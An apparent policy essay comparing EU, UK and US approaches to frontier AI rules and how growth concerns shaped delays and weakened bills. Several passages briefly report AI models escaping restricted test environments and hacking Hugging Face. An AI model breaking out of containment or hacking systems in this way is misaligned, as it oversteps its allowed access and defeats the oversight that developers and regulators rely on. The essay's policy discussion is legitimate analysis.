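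Concern about costs and growth, unlike missing standards, can explain why legislators moved machinery, gave mid-sized firms lower fines and weakened the duty to train staff. The stated reasons for the Omnibus include "competitiveness and innovation" and the "vital role" of mid-sized firms in the economy. Machinery is one of Europe's largest export industries, and negotiators failed to reach a deal at one meeting largely because they disagreed over machinery and medical devices. The savings matter most to small suppliers, but a delay only postpones the expense of complying.

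Between refusing a pause in July 2025 and proposing one in November, the Commission saw the standards bodies miss their second deadline and heard Draghi call for a delay, so the order of events doesn't show which reason mattered more. Most likely, the missing standards created the problem and concern about growth made delay the preferred solution. If so, the EU might have delayed the high-risk rules even without the Draghi report, but it would probably have done less for machinery and mid-sized firms.

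The effect of American pressure is harder to assess. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. Such threats may have strengthened the case for a delay, which also helps American firms that sell hiring or credit software in Europe. But there is little public evidence that they caused it, and the Omnibus doesn't look like a concession to Washington, because the EU kept the Act's duties on models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Those duties are the part of the Act that American developers would most want to change, since 26 of the 33 such models on Epoch AI's list came from American companies.

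### The dispute over the 10^25 line

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by July 2025, France and Germany were pushing the EU to raise the 10^25 threshold to ease the burden on local companies. They had already tried to weaken this part of the law in November 2023, when they and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the models underlying other AI products with codes of conduct.

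Others wanted a change because advances in AI seemed to have made the threshold outdated. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and one of the best-known people warning about its dangers, was among the experts who favoured revising it and adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Act already lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, so these experts presumably wanted an easier or clearer procedure. With rebuttals, the Commission would examine each model before exempting it, whereas a higher threshold would exempt every model below it unless the Commission singled one out.

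Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has compute estimates for 25 of the 33 models. If the EU had set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as California and South Korea did, only two of those 25 would have exceeded it by these estimates, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The exempt models would have included both of Mistral's, estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but also OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Many of the estimates are rough, and Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from test scores is off by a factor of about two on average.

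Most of the newly exempt models would have been American, but the largest American developers would have gained little, because a company with even one model above the new threshold would still have needed staff and procedures to meet the heavier duties. Only a company whose models all fell below it, as Mistral's did in mid-2025, could have avoided those duties altogether. A higher threshold would therefore have fit well with what France and Germany wanted.

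The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, though Parliament or the Council can object, and it preferred to keep the question out of the Omnibus. In February 2026 its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, described a possible revision as "tentatively scheduled for 2026". The Commission had still not committed to an update in April, the date of its most recent reported position, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In September von der Leyen was calling for something closer to restraint than to a looser limit, judging by the headline of Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI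 models* (2026).

No reliable public count exists of how many models are now above the threshold. Besides the 33 on its list, Epoch AI found 22 that were probably below the threshold but might be above it. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to cross it in the following months, so the total is probably well above 33. Because the EU has not changed the threshold, its heaviest duties now apply to more models.

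### Strict duties and few inspectors

More models also mean more work for the AI Office. Its AI safety unit had about 40 staff, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That is little more than one person for each model on Epoch AI's old list, and probably less than one for each model above the threshold today. Someone who wanted strict supervision might therefore support a higher threshold so that the staff could concentrate on the most dangerous models.

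The New York Times also reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more. They worried that acting would hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not act too. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, complained that enforcement was weaker than he wanted. A gap in what the Act covers may matter as much as the shortage of staff. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it wasn't clear that the Commission could act when OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

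The AI Office has at least begun to use its powers. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties rely on what developers declare about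 their own models, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

Regulators normally start by asking questions, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. That is too short to tell whether it is holding back for the sake of growth or still learning how to do the job.

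## Why has the UK promised binding AI rules and not passed them?

The EU has written duties for frontier models into law and now has to enforce them, but Britain has not yet done so. Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won the election that July and has governed since, under two prime ministers, without introducing a bill to keep the promise. It has instead announced a bill that would press regulators to support economic growth.

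### Two years of delay

Labour inherited a policy of light regulation. By 2022 the Conservative government had told existing regulators to oversee how people used AI and had avoided regulating the technology itself, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 the government founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models that developers agree to share.

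In its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, the new Labour government promised only to look for suitable legislation. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill in 2025 would make the developers' voluntary commitments binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

The government's next big announcement, on 13 January 2025, was the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In it, the technology investor Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations, mostly for building data centres, opening up public data and getting people to use AI. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that month, Kyle (2025) called the plan a "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth" and mentioned safety as something the government was already taking steps to ensure.

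The government repeatedly delayed its AI bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put it off to stay in line with Donald Trump's new administration. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle wanted a bigger bill that also dealt with copyright. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included no AI bill, an absence the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called conspicuous.

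Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) contrasts Starmer's focus on growth, which Starmer expected to come partly from AI, with Burnham's interest in the cost of living, regional power and social care. The change of leader didn't revive the bill, which suggests that Starmer's hopes for growth were not the only obstacle.

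Burnham let his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet. Narayan's post gives him a mild version of the dual mandate. It is split between the Cabinet Office and the business department, so the minister who would have to write limits for AI companies works partly for a department that exists to help companies grow.

MPs soon began asking Narayan about the missing rules. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked him in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) called for immediate action. The committee found that the government had focused on the growth benefits of AI, but had also taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially those to national security.

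### What the growth duty requires

The Deregulation Act 2015 requires many British regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth", and in particular to act only when needed and in proportion to the problem. This growth duty has applied since 2017. "Have regard" is a fairly weak instruction, because the Act doesn't set how much weight a regulator should give to growth.

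The Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in the May 2026 King's Speech, would strengthen the duty. According to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), a list of leading regulators, including the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), would get "a clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth" without undermining core functions such as safety. Ministers could issue "strategic steers" that define what growth means for each regulator, and regulators would have to report on their progress. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, describes the new requirement as actively supporting growth, which is more than considering it.

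The government denies that this is deregulation, and in the same notes it promises that regulators will continue to prioritise their core duties. But a regulator can't put both growth and safety first. Often it won't have to choose, since answering applications faster helps growth and endangers nobody. When it does have to choose between a large investment and a small extra risk, a steer from a minister could decide it. HSE's ceiling on risk is a guideline, so HSE could move it without a vote in Parliament. Pressure for growth would probably have more effect in the band below the ceiling, where HSE already weighs the cost of each safeguard against the risk it removes and might begin to count lost growth as part of that cost.

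Chris Carr, who spent three years developing proposals for a broader bill on regulators, expects the new growth duty to change little because it adds to all the other duties a regulator has (*The Regulating For Growth Bill*, 2026). The business department once tried to count the duties of Natural England, the conservation regulator, and gave up at 400. Carr also says that most regulators he knows already support growth as far as the law and their budgets allow.

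Carr also recalls former heads of the water and energy regulators telling him they had so many duties that one would always justify whatever they wanted to do. He concludes that Parliament should remove duties, not add more. If he is right, a stronger growth duty would mostly help officials who already wanted to be lenient, or who had a minister telling them to be.

None of this can explain why Britain has no limit on frontier models. No regulator is responsible for those models, and AISI is not a regulator, so there is no limit for the growth duty to loosen. The duty would matter if Parliament created an AI regulator and ministers added it to the list of regulators the duty covers. The new regulator would then have a mandate to prioritise growth before it had set any thresholds.

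### Suspending safety rules for a trial

The other half of the bill would create "sandboxes", supervised trials of new products in real conditions. During a trial, the government could have laws "modified or suspended" for technologies including medicines, self-steering ships and AI. The government promises strict safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. If a trial succeeds, the bill would let ministers quickly make the legal change permanent.

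Carr suspects that this means a very broad "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers change Acts of Parliament without passing another Act. He hopes so, because Parliament can't keep up with technology. Electric scooters, for example, are still illegal on public roads, years after the transport department proposed a bill to deal with them.

The government's strongest example is medical scans. Over the past year, hospitals took more than four weeks to report on each of nearly 750,000 imaging cases, and each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10%. A rule that stops AI from reading scans can therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them.

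But a short trial is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an AI system reads the scans of 1,000 patients without a radiologist and makes no serious mistakes. With 95% confidence, that rules out only error rates above about one in 334. At that rate, the system would make more than 2,200 serious mistakes in 750,000 cases. Radiologists make mistakes too, so the trial would have to compare the two, which would take many more patients. A minister eager for growth might well be satisfied long before then, because a small trial could show that the system was fast and popular.

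Britain has no frontier safety rules for a sandbox to suspend. If Parliament later passed such rules, the sandbox power could apply to them too, unless the legislation excluded them.

The bill isn't law yet. In May, the law firm Pinsent Masons expected it to reach Parliament in the coming months. On 7 September, Chancellor John Healey was still promising the sandbox powers for 2027 in HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). He gave delivery robots, new medical treatments and defence technology as possible uses.

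### Ten gaps

The most detailed case for an AI law came from MPs, most of them from the governing party. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The first is that the framework doesn't define acceptable harm or risk thresholds. That is a sensible place to start, because an official with the power to stop a dangerous model would need those definitions to decide when to use it.

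Several of the other gaps concern information. The government has no legal right to test a model before release. Developers don't have to provide evidence that a model is safe, let independent experts check their claims or report serious incidents. The government also has no power to halt a release, and there are too few controls on models that companies train and use internally. The committee wants stronger safeguards for models that people can download, better ways for victims to get redress and more protection for whistleblowers.

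The MPs insist that the government, which answers to Parliament, should ultimately decide how much risk society accepts. At the Seoul summit, governments left most of that decision to developers. The MPs are less decisive about how to change this. They describe five approaches: targeted rules, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They think Britain may need all five and ask the government to work out how to combine them.

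The committee justifies all this by arguing that AI will spread through the economy only if people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. The government has made a similar argument. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Narayan had told a committee that Britain would seize the opportunity of AI only if people adopted it with trust, but he and the MPs disagree about whether trust requires a law.

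### International principles first

Burnham gave his answer on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said AISI had just written to warn him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though AISI stressed that this was highly uncertain. He added that companies and public bodies had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

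Burnham proposed four principles. People should keep control of AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and everyone should aim to maximise the benefits while keeping powerful models away from bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presented the proposal as a call for nations to agree that humans must always stay in control. Burnham wants to pursue an agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

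Byrne welcomed the principles, which match several of the gaps his committee identified. But none of them defines an acceptable level of risk, and they aren't yet binding. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) notes that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing domestic protections before the international talks finish.

Six days later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds made that option look less likely. He told the BBC on 6 December that legislating would be a problem if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. The day before, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for such testing to become standard, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

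### Would developers leave?

A serious version of Reynolds's warning concerns AISI's early access to American models. Officials also fear that a new regulator could end that access, Constantin writes, citing the Guardian. AISI has no legal right to the models, so a developer annoyed by a new law could stop sharing them. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. A government that learned this only after release would have less time to protect its hospitals and power stations.

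The committee's proposed right of access would only partly solve this. It could require a developer to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it couldn't make the developer sell there.

Europe provides the best test of whether developers would leave a market over regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, although the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The EU's economy is roughly five times the size of Britain's, so leaving Britain would cost them much less. But Britain could make compliance very cheap by accepting the tests and reports that developers already prepare for the EU and California. Reynolds's fear is most plausible for a rule that existed only in Britain and delayed every release, such as compulsory approval by a slow regulator. OpenAI seems very unlikely to leave Britain because it had to give the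 government a copy of an incident report it already owed to the European Commission.

Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law. He is right that Parliament can't slow down a laboratory in California, and Byrne's committee accepts that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The government apparently agrees in some circumstances. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government used a clause in a cybersecurity bill to seek powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

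### The case for fewer rules

Reynolds objected to Britain legislating alone. In *Taming Leviathan* (2026), John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former Labour minister, argue that Britain has too much regulation in general. They blame the incentives ministers face. Ministers are under constant pressure to respond to each new risk with a rule, and because businesses and consumers bear the cost, the rule looks free to the department that writes it. The number of British regulators has grown by more than 30% since 2000, and the smallest firms spend around 18 times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones.

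Kingman and Vadera propose capping the total cost of regulation at its July 2024 level for the rest of this Parliament, cutting regulators' staff and creating an Innovation Office to run sandboxes. Under the cap, if an AI safety law cost businesses £50 million a year and prevented an expected £1 billion of harm, ministers would still have to cut the cost of other rules by £50 million. That is a small sum for a whole government, so the cap wouldn't prevent a law for a handful of developers, but it would be a much bigger obstacle to rules for every firm that uses AI.

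They would also review major rules within five years. That is too slow for an AI law, because the compute used in the largest training run would grow about 2,000-fold in that time at the rate Epoch AI projects.

This account of incentives is compatible with the history of the dual mandate, in which officials neglected safety because people notice new factories more than prevented accidents. After a scandal, ministers get credit for acting, and rules accumulate. Before the first disaster, hardly any voters ask for protection, while investors are already asking for permission. Dangerous frontier models have so far mostly been at this earlier stage, although the hacking incidents of 2026 have begun to change that.

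### Growth, America or doubt?

A wish for growth can't fully explain the broken promise. Labour's 2024 manifesto made growth the party's first priority and also promised binding AI rules, so the two didn't seem incompatible then. A law covering a few developers, nearly all of them American, would also have cost British companies little.

The main change between the promise and the first long delay was in the US government. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. A month later, the Guardian reported that ministers wanted to stay in line with him. Britain has a lot to lose from a quarrel with the US. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain during Trump's state visit in September 2025, and that December the US suspended the accompanying technology agreement in a trade dispute. The evidence that fear of the US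 government stopped the AI bill still comes mostly from anonymous briefings, and ministers have good reason not to confirm it.

Ministers speak more openly about depending on American companies. Reynolds gave it as his reason, and the government has little bargaining power when the same few developers supply its models, its businesses' software and AISI's early warnings. People also move between government and the companies. Onwurah complained in her letter that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Holding both roles is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that he influenced the bill.

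Ministers are also unsure what a law should contain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said at Labour's party conference in September 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Campaigners' demands ranged from a ban on superintelligence to protection from harms that AI is already causing. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

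Narayan's own, weaker argument was that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the electricity and data centres to build one and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer quoted by Breese called this an overstatement. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without permission, but training is legal with a licence, and infringement is rarely a crime. British copyright law also hardly applies to training abroad, where companies build most frontier models. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of an image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

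Doubt is a good reason to postpone a comprehensive bill, but not to leave developers without a duty to report incidents. Reporting would cost them almost nothing, and Burnham himself wants them to do it. Lack of parliamentary time may be part of the reason the promised rules have not passed, since Carr says governments struggle to fit in new laws, but the government did find time for a bill about growth in May 2026.

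The most likely explanation is that American politics stopped the bill in early 2025, the attempt to include copyright delayed it further, and dependence on American developers is now the main obstacle. The hope of growth matters mostly because it makes ministers less willing to put access to those developers' models at risk. Ministers who expect AI to make the country richer will see losing access to the best models as a disaster, and will accept a good deal of risk from AI to avoid even a small chance of it.

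Both sides now base their arguments on economic growth. Byrne's committee thinks Britain will become richer if people trust AI, and Reynolds is afraid of losing the models. A modest law that copied duties from Europe and California could satisfy both. But neither argument supports a limit strict enough to give up some of Britain's growth for a lower chance of catastrophe. The MPs' question about how much harm is acceptable concerns this trade-off, and the government has not yet answered it.

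## How has the US set limits while promising to lead the world in AI?

The US has no national limit on how dangerous an AI model may be. For 15 months the federal government required developers to report on their largest models, but it now relies on voluntary pledges. California and New York have passed binding laws that cover the same few companies. Both states weakened their bills before passing them, and anyone can compare the published versions to see which provisions changed.

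### A reporting duty that lasted 15 months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations to notify the Commerce Department, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of its safety tests. The order set no risk threshold, so a company could report alarming results and still release the model.

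Biden also hoped for economic gains from AI. In the order, his White House wrote about helping people "safely enjoy the gains and opportunities from technological innovation".

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Grok 3, the first model known to pass the order's reporting threshold, came out a month later, so the government dropped the threshold just as models were starting to reach it. The reporting duty couldn't have stopped a release, so the government lost only information. In June 2026 Trump created a review of new models, but developers can decline it, which they couldn't do with Biden's reporting duty. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the new review as a full circle.

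### Dominance as a reason for light rules

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump told his advisers to write a plan for American dominance in AI. The White House published the AI Action Plan, formally titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. In its opening statement, Trump wrote that new technologies could "spark entirely new industries" and change the global balance of power, so the United States had to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

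Most of the plan is about removing obstacles. It recommends cutting regulations that hold AI back and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, including one to speed up the building of data centres and one to promote exports of American AI, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The plan also has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models for national security risks, but it doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer would have to stop.

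The plan's case for light rules is based on both economic growth and rivalry with China, which don't always support the same policy. A safety rule that reduces output very little is easy to accept if the aim is growth, but it can still look dangerous to a government trying to stay ahead of China if it takes time.

In June 2026, David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's "AI czar", warned that overregulation could cause the United States to lose its AI lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). By that estimate, a compulsory three-month halt in development would use up a third to a half of the lead.

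A three-month test before release would delay a developer much less than a pause would. Its researchers could keep working on the next model while testers examined the finished one, so the company would lose three months of sales and some feedback from users but little or no research time. A duty to publish a safety plan causes no delay. Sacks's argument is therefore a serious objection to a pause, a weaker one to compulsory testing and hardly an objection to the laws that California and New York passed. The argument also holds only if China would not slow down in return.

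The administration has asked other governments to regulate lightly as well. At a G20 meeting in early September 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, promoted the "Carolina Principles". Countries that sign agree to apply existing laws to AI first and write new rules only for really new problems. "Policymakers do not need to approach each innovation in isolation," Kratsios said, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. China had reportedly signed, but hadn't confirmed it.

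If China did sign, it agreed to an approach it doesn't follow at home, where developers must pass security assessments before launching many AI services. The principles would still suit American companies, which sell to most of the G20 and would face fewer new rules. But the companies didn't all agree. At the same event, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, urged governments to set up safety testing.

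### Fifty sets of rules

A light national policy has limited effect if states can write stricter laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to form a team to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. A president can't repeal a state's law by executive order, so California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later as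 planned.

The order mainly argues that American companies need freedom to innovate in order to win, and that fifty different sets of rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. It also objects that some states are in effect regulating the whole country, and that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination could push developers to make their models give false answers.

The complaint about fifty sets of rules is a good one when the rules cover how businesses use AI. A ten-person company that sells hiring software nationwide might have to learn a different definition of unfair treatment for each state and pay a lawyer to explain each one.

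The complaint is much weaker for frontier models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and these companies can afford lawyers. Different state rules also don't always conflict. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Developers would face a real conflict if one state required something that another banned.

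The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also prepares for a national standard. It allows state officials to let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. The law also stops Californian cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models, which extends Trump's argument about state rules to local ones.

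### From a ban on dangerous releases to a duty to publish

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stronger. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, would have forbidden developers to release a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, an outside audit every year.

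Of the American AI bills that have reached a governor or president, SB 1047 probably came closest to setting a real risk threshold, because it barred developers from going ahead if the risk was "unreasonable." The bill didn't put a number on that risk, so judges would have had to work out what the word meant.

Both sides argued about the bill's effect on growth. Fortune (2024) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called it "light-touch" and said it would not impede innovation in any way. OpenAI wrote to him that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were Californian and objected that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

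Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the country according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But SB 53 also singles out the largest models, with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so Newsom's complaint about size can't fully explain his veto. The two bills differ in what developers must do and in the penalties if they don't. The cost to the industry is therefore a more likely reason, although in the meantime a report from experts Newsom had appointed had also recommended the kind of transparency rules that SB 53 contains.

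Legislators weakened SB 53 before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which were to start in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will send recommendations to the legislature once a year.

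A less obvious change is that developers now have to report the theft of a frontier model, or a loss of control over one, only if it leads to death or injury or falls under another part of the definition of an incident. Officials most need to hear about a stolen model before anyone uses it, and SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft at once if it clearly raised the risk of a critical harm.

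Under the higher revenue floor, a start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model above 10^26 FLOP and be required to publish only a short report when it releases the model. The report lists details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and doesn't have to include a risk assessment.

An early draft of California's SB 53 defined a catastrophe as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law lowered that number to more than 50. The change only widens the range of disasters that a company has to discuss in its safety framework, and SB 53 doesn't forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. The company chooses its own thresholds and can change them later, provided it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

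### New York comes down to California's level

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. Like SB 1047, the act would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But it was narrower than SB 53 in one way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that, under RAISE, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions.

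The AI industry also used the argument about growth against New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, said that the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, was promoting laws that would stop the country from leading in AI jobs and innovation, and it promised to spend heavily against his campaign for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, little more than a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She said it built on California's law and created a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states.

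| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP, or 3 × 10^25 to modify such a model | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, or distilled from such a model | 10^26 FLOP |
| Cost or revenue floor | $100 million to train the model | $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | $100 million to train the model, $5 million if distilled | $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties |
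| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each model | Write and follow a safety plan | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each model |
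| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The best-known number, 10^26 FLOP, is the same in every column, but almost all the other terms became looser. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on computing for a model and then breaks the law in a way that hurts someone. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million, while SB 53 allows $1 million, or 0.1% of what the developer spent. Even for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

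The California committee recorded that it was answering opponents, who had argued mainly about innovation. This is good evidence that growth arguments affect limits, but it doesn't show that every change was a mistake. Some of SB 1047's duties may have been unworkable, and Anthropic, which wanted a law, supported the weaker SB 53. Wiener had also learned from the veto that a strong bill could end with no law.

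States have not simply competed to offer AI companies the weakest rules. California, which has the most AI companies to lose, passed the first law. New York relaxed its Act only enough to roughly match California's, keeping a shorter deadline for reports and a higher penalty for repeat violations. Developers had little to gain by threatening to move, since New York's law applies to models offered in the state wherever they are built. But they could ask for one set of rules, and both governors were willing to agree to the less strict standard.

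### Four layers and no risk level

The federal government's main response to the dangers of frontier models is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord followed several incidents in which models reached outside their test environments.

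*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and should make sure the models don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, a committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

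A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord originally set no deadlines. In December the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The promise on board committees is weaker, saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold a meeting by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing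 their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore hire an auditor by the end of December and get its first report years later.

The accord also has no risk threshold. Suppose an auditor found that a model would let one novice in ten make a working chemical weapon. The directors would have to make sure the company dealt with the problem, but the accord doesn't specify whether reducing the figure to one in 20 would be enough, or one in a million. It is weaker here than the Seoul commitments of 2024, under which companies promised to define intolerable risks. It is stronger on auditors and directors, which could matter a great deal if the auditors are good.

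It is uncertain whether the audits will be good. Desai (2026), the head of an auditing firm, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its controls and then report favourably on those controls. Desai's company sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but there is a precedent for her concern. America's first steamboat inspections failed in much the same way when boat owners could choose and pay their inspectors.

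### The administration's case for pledges

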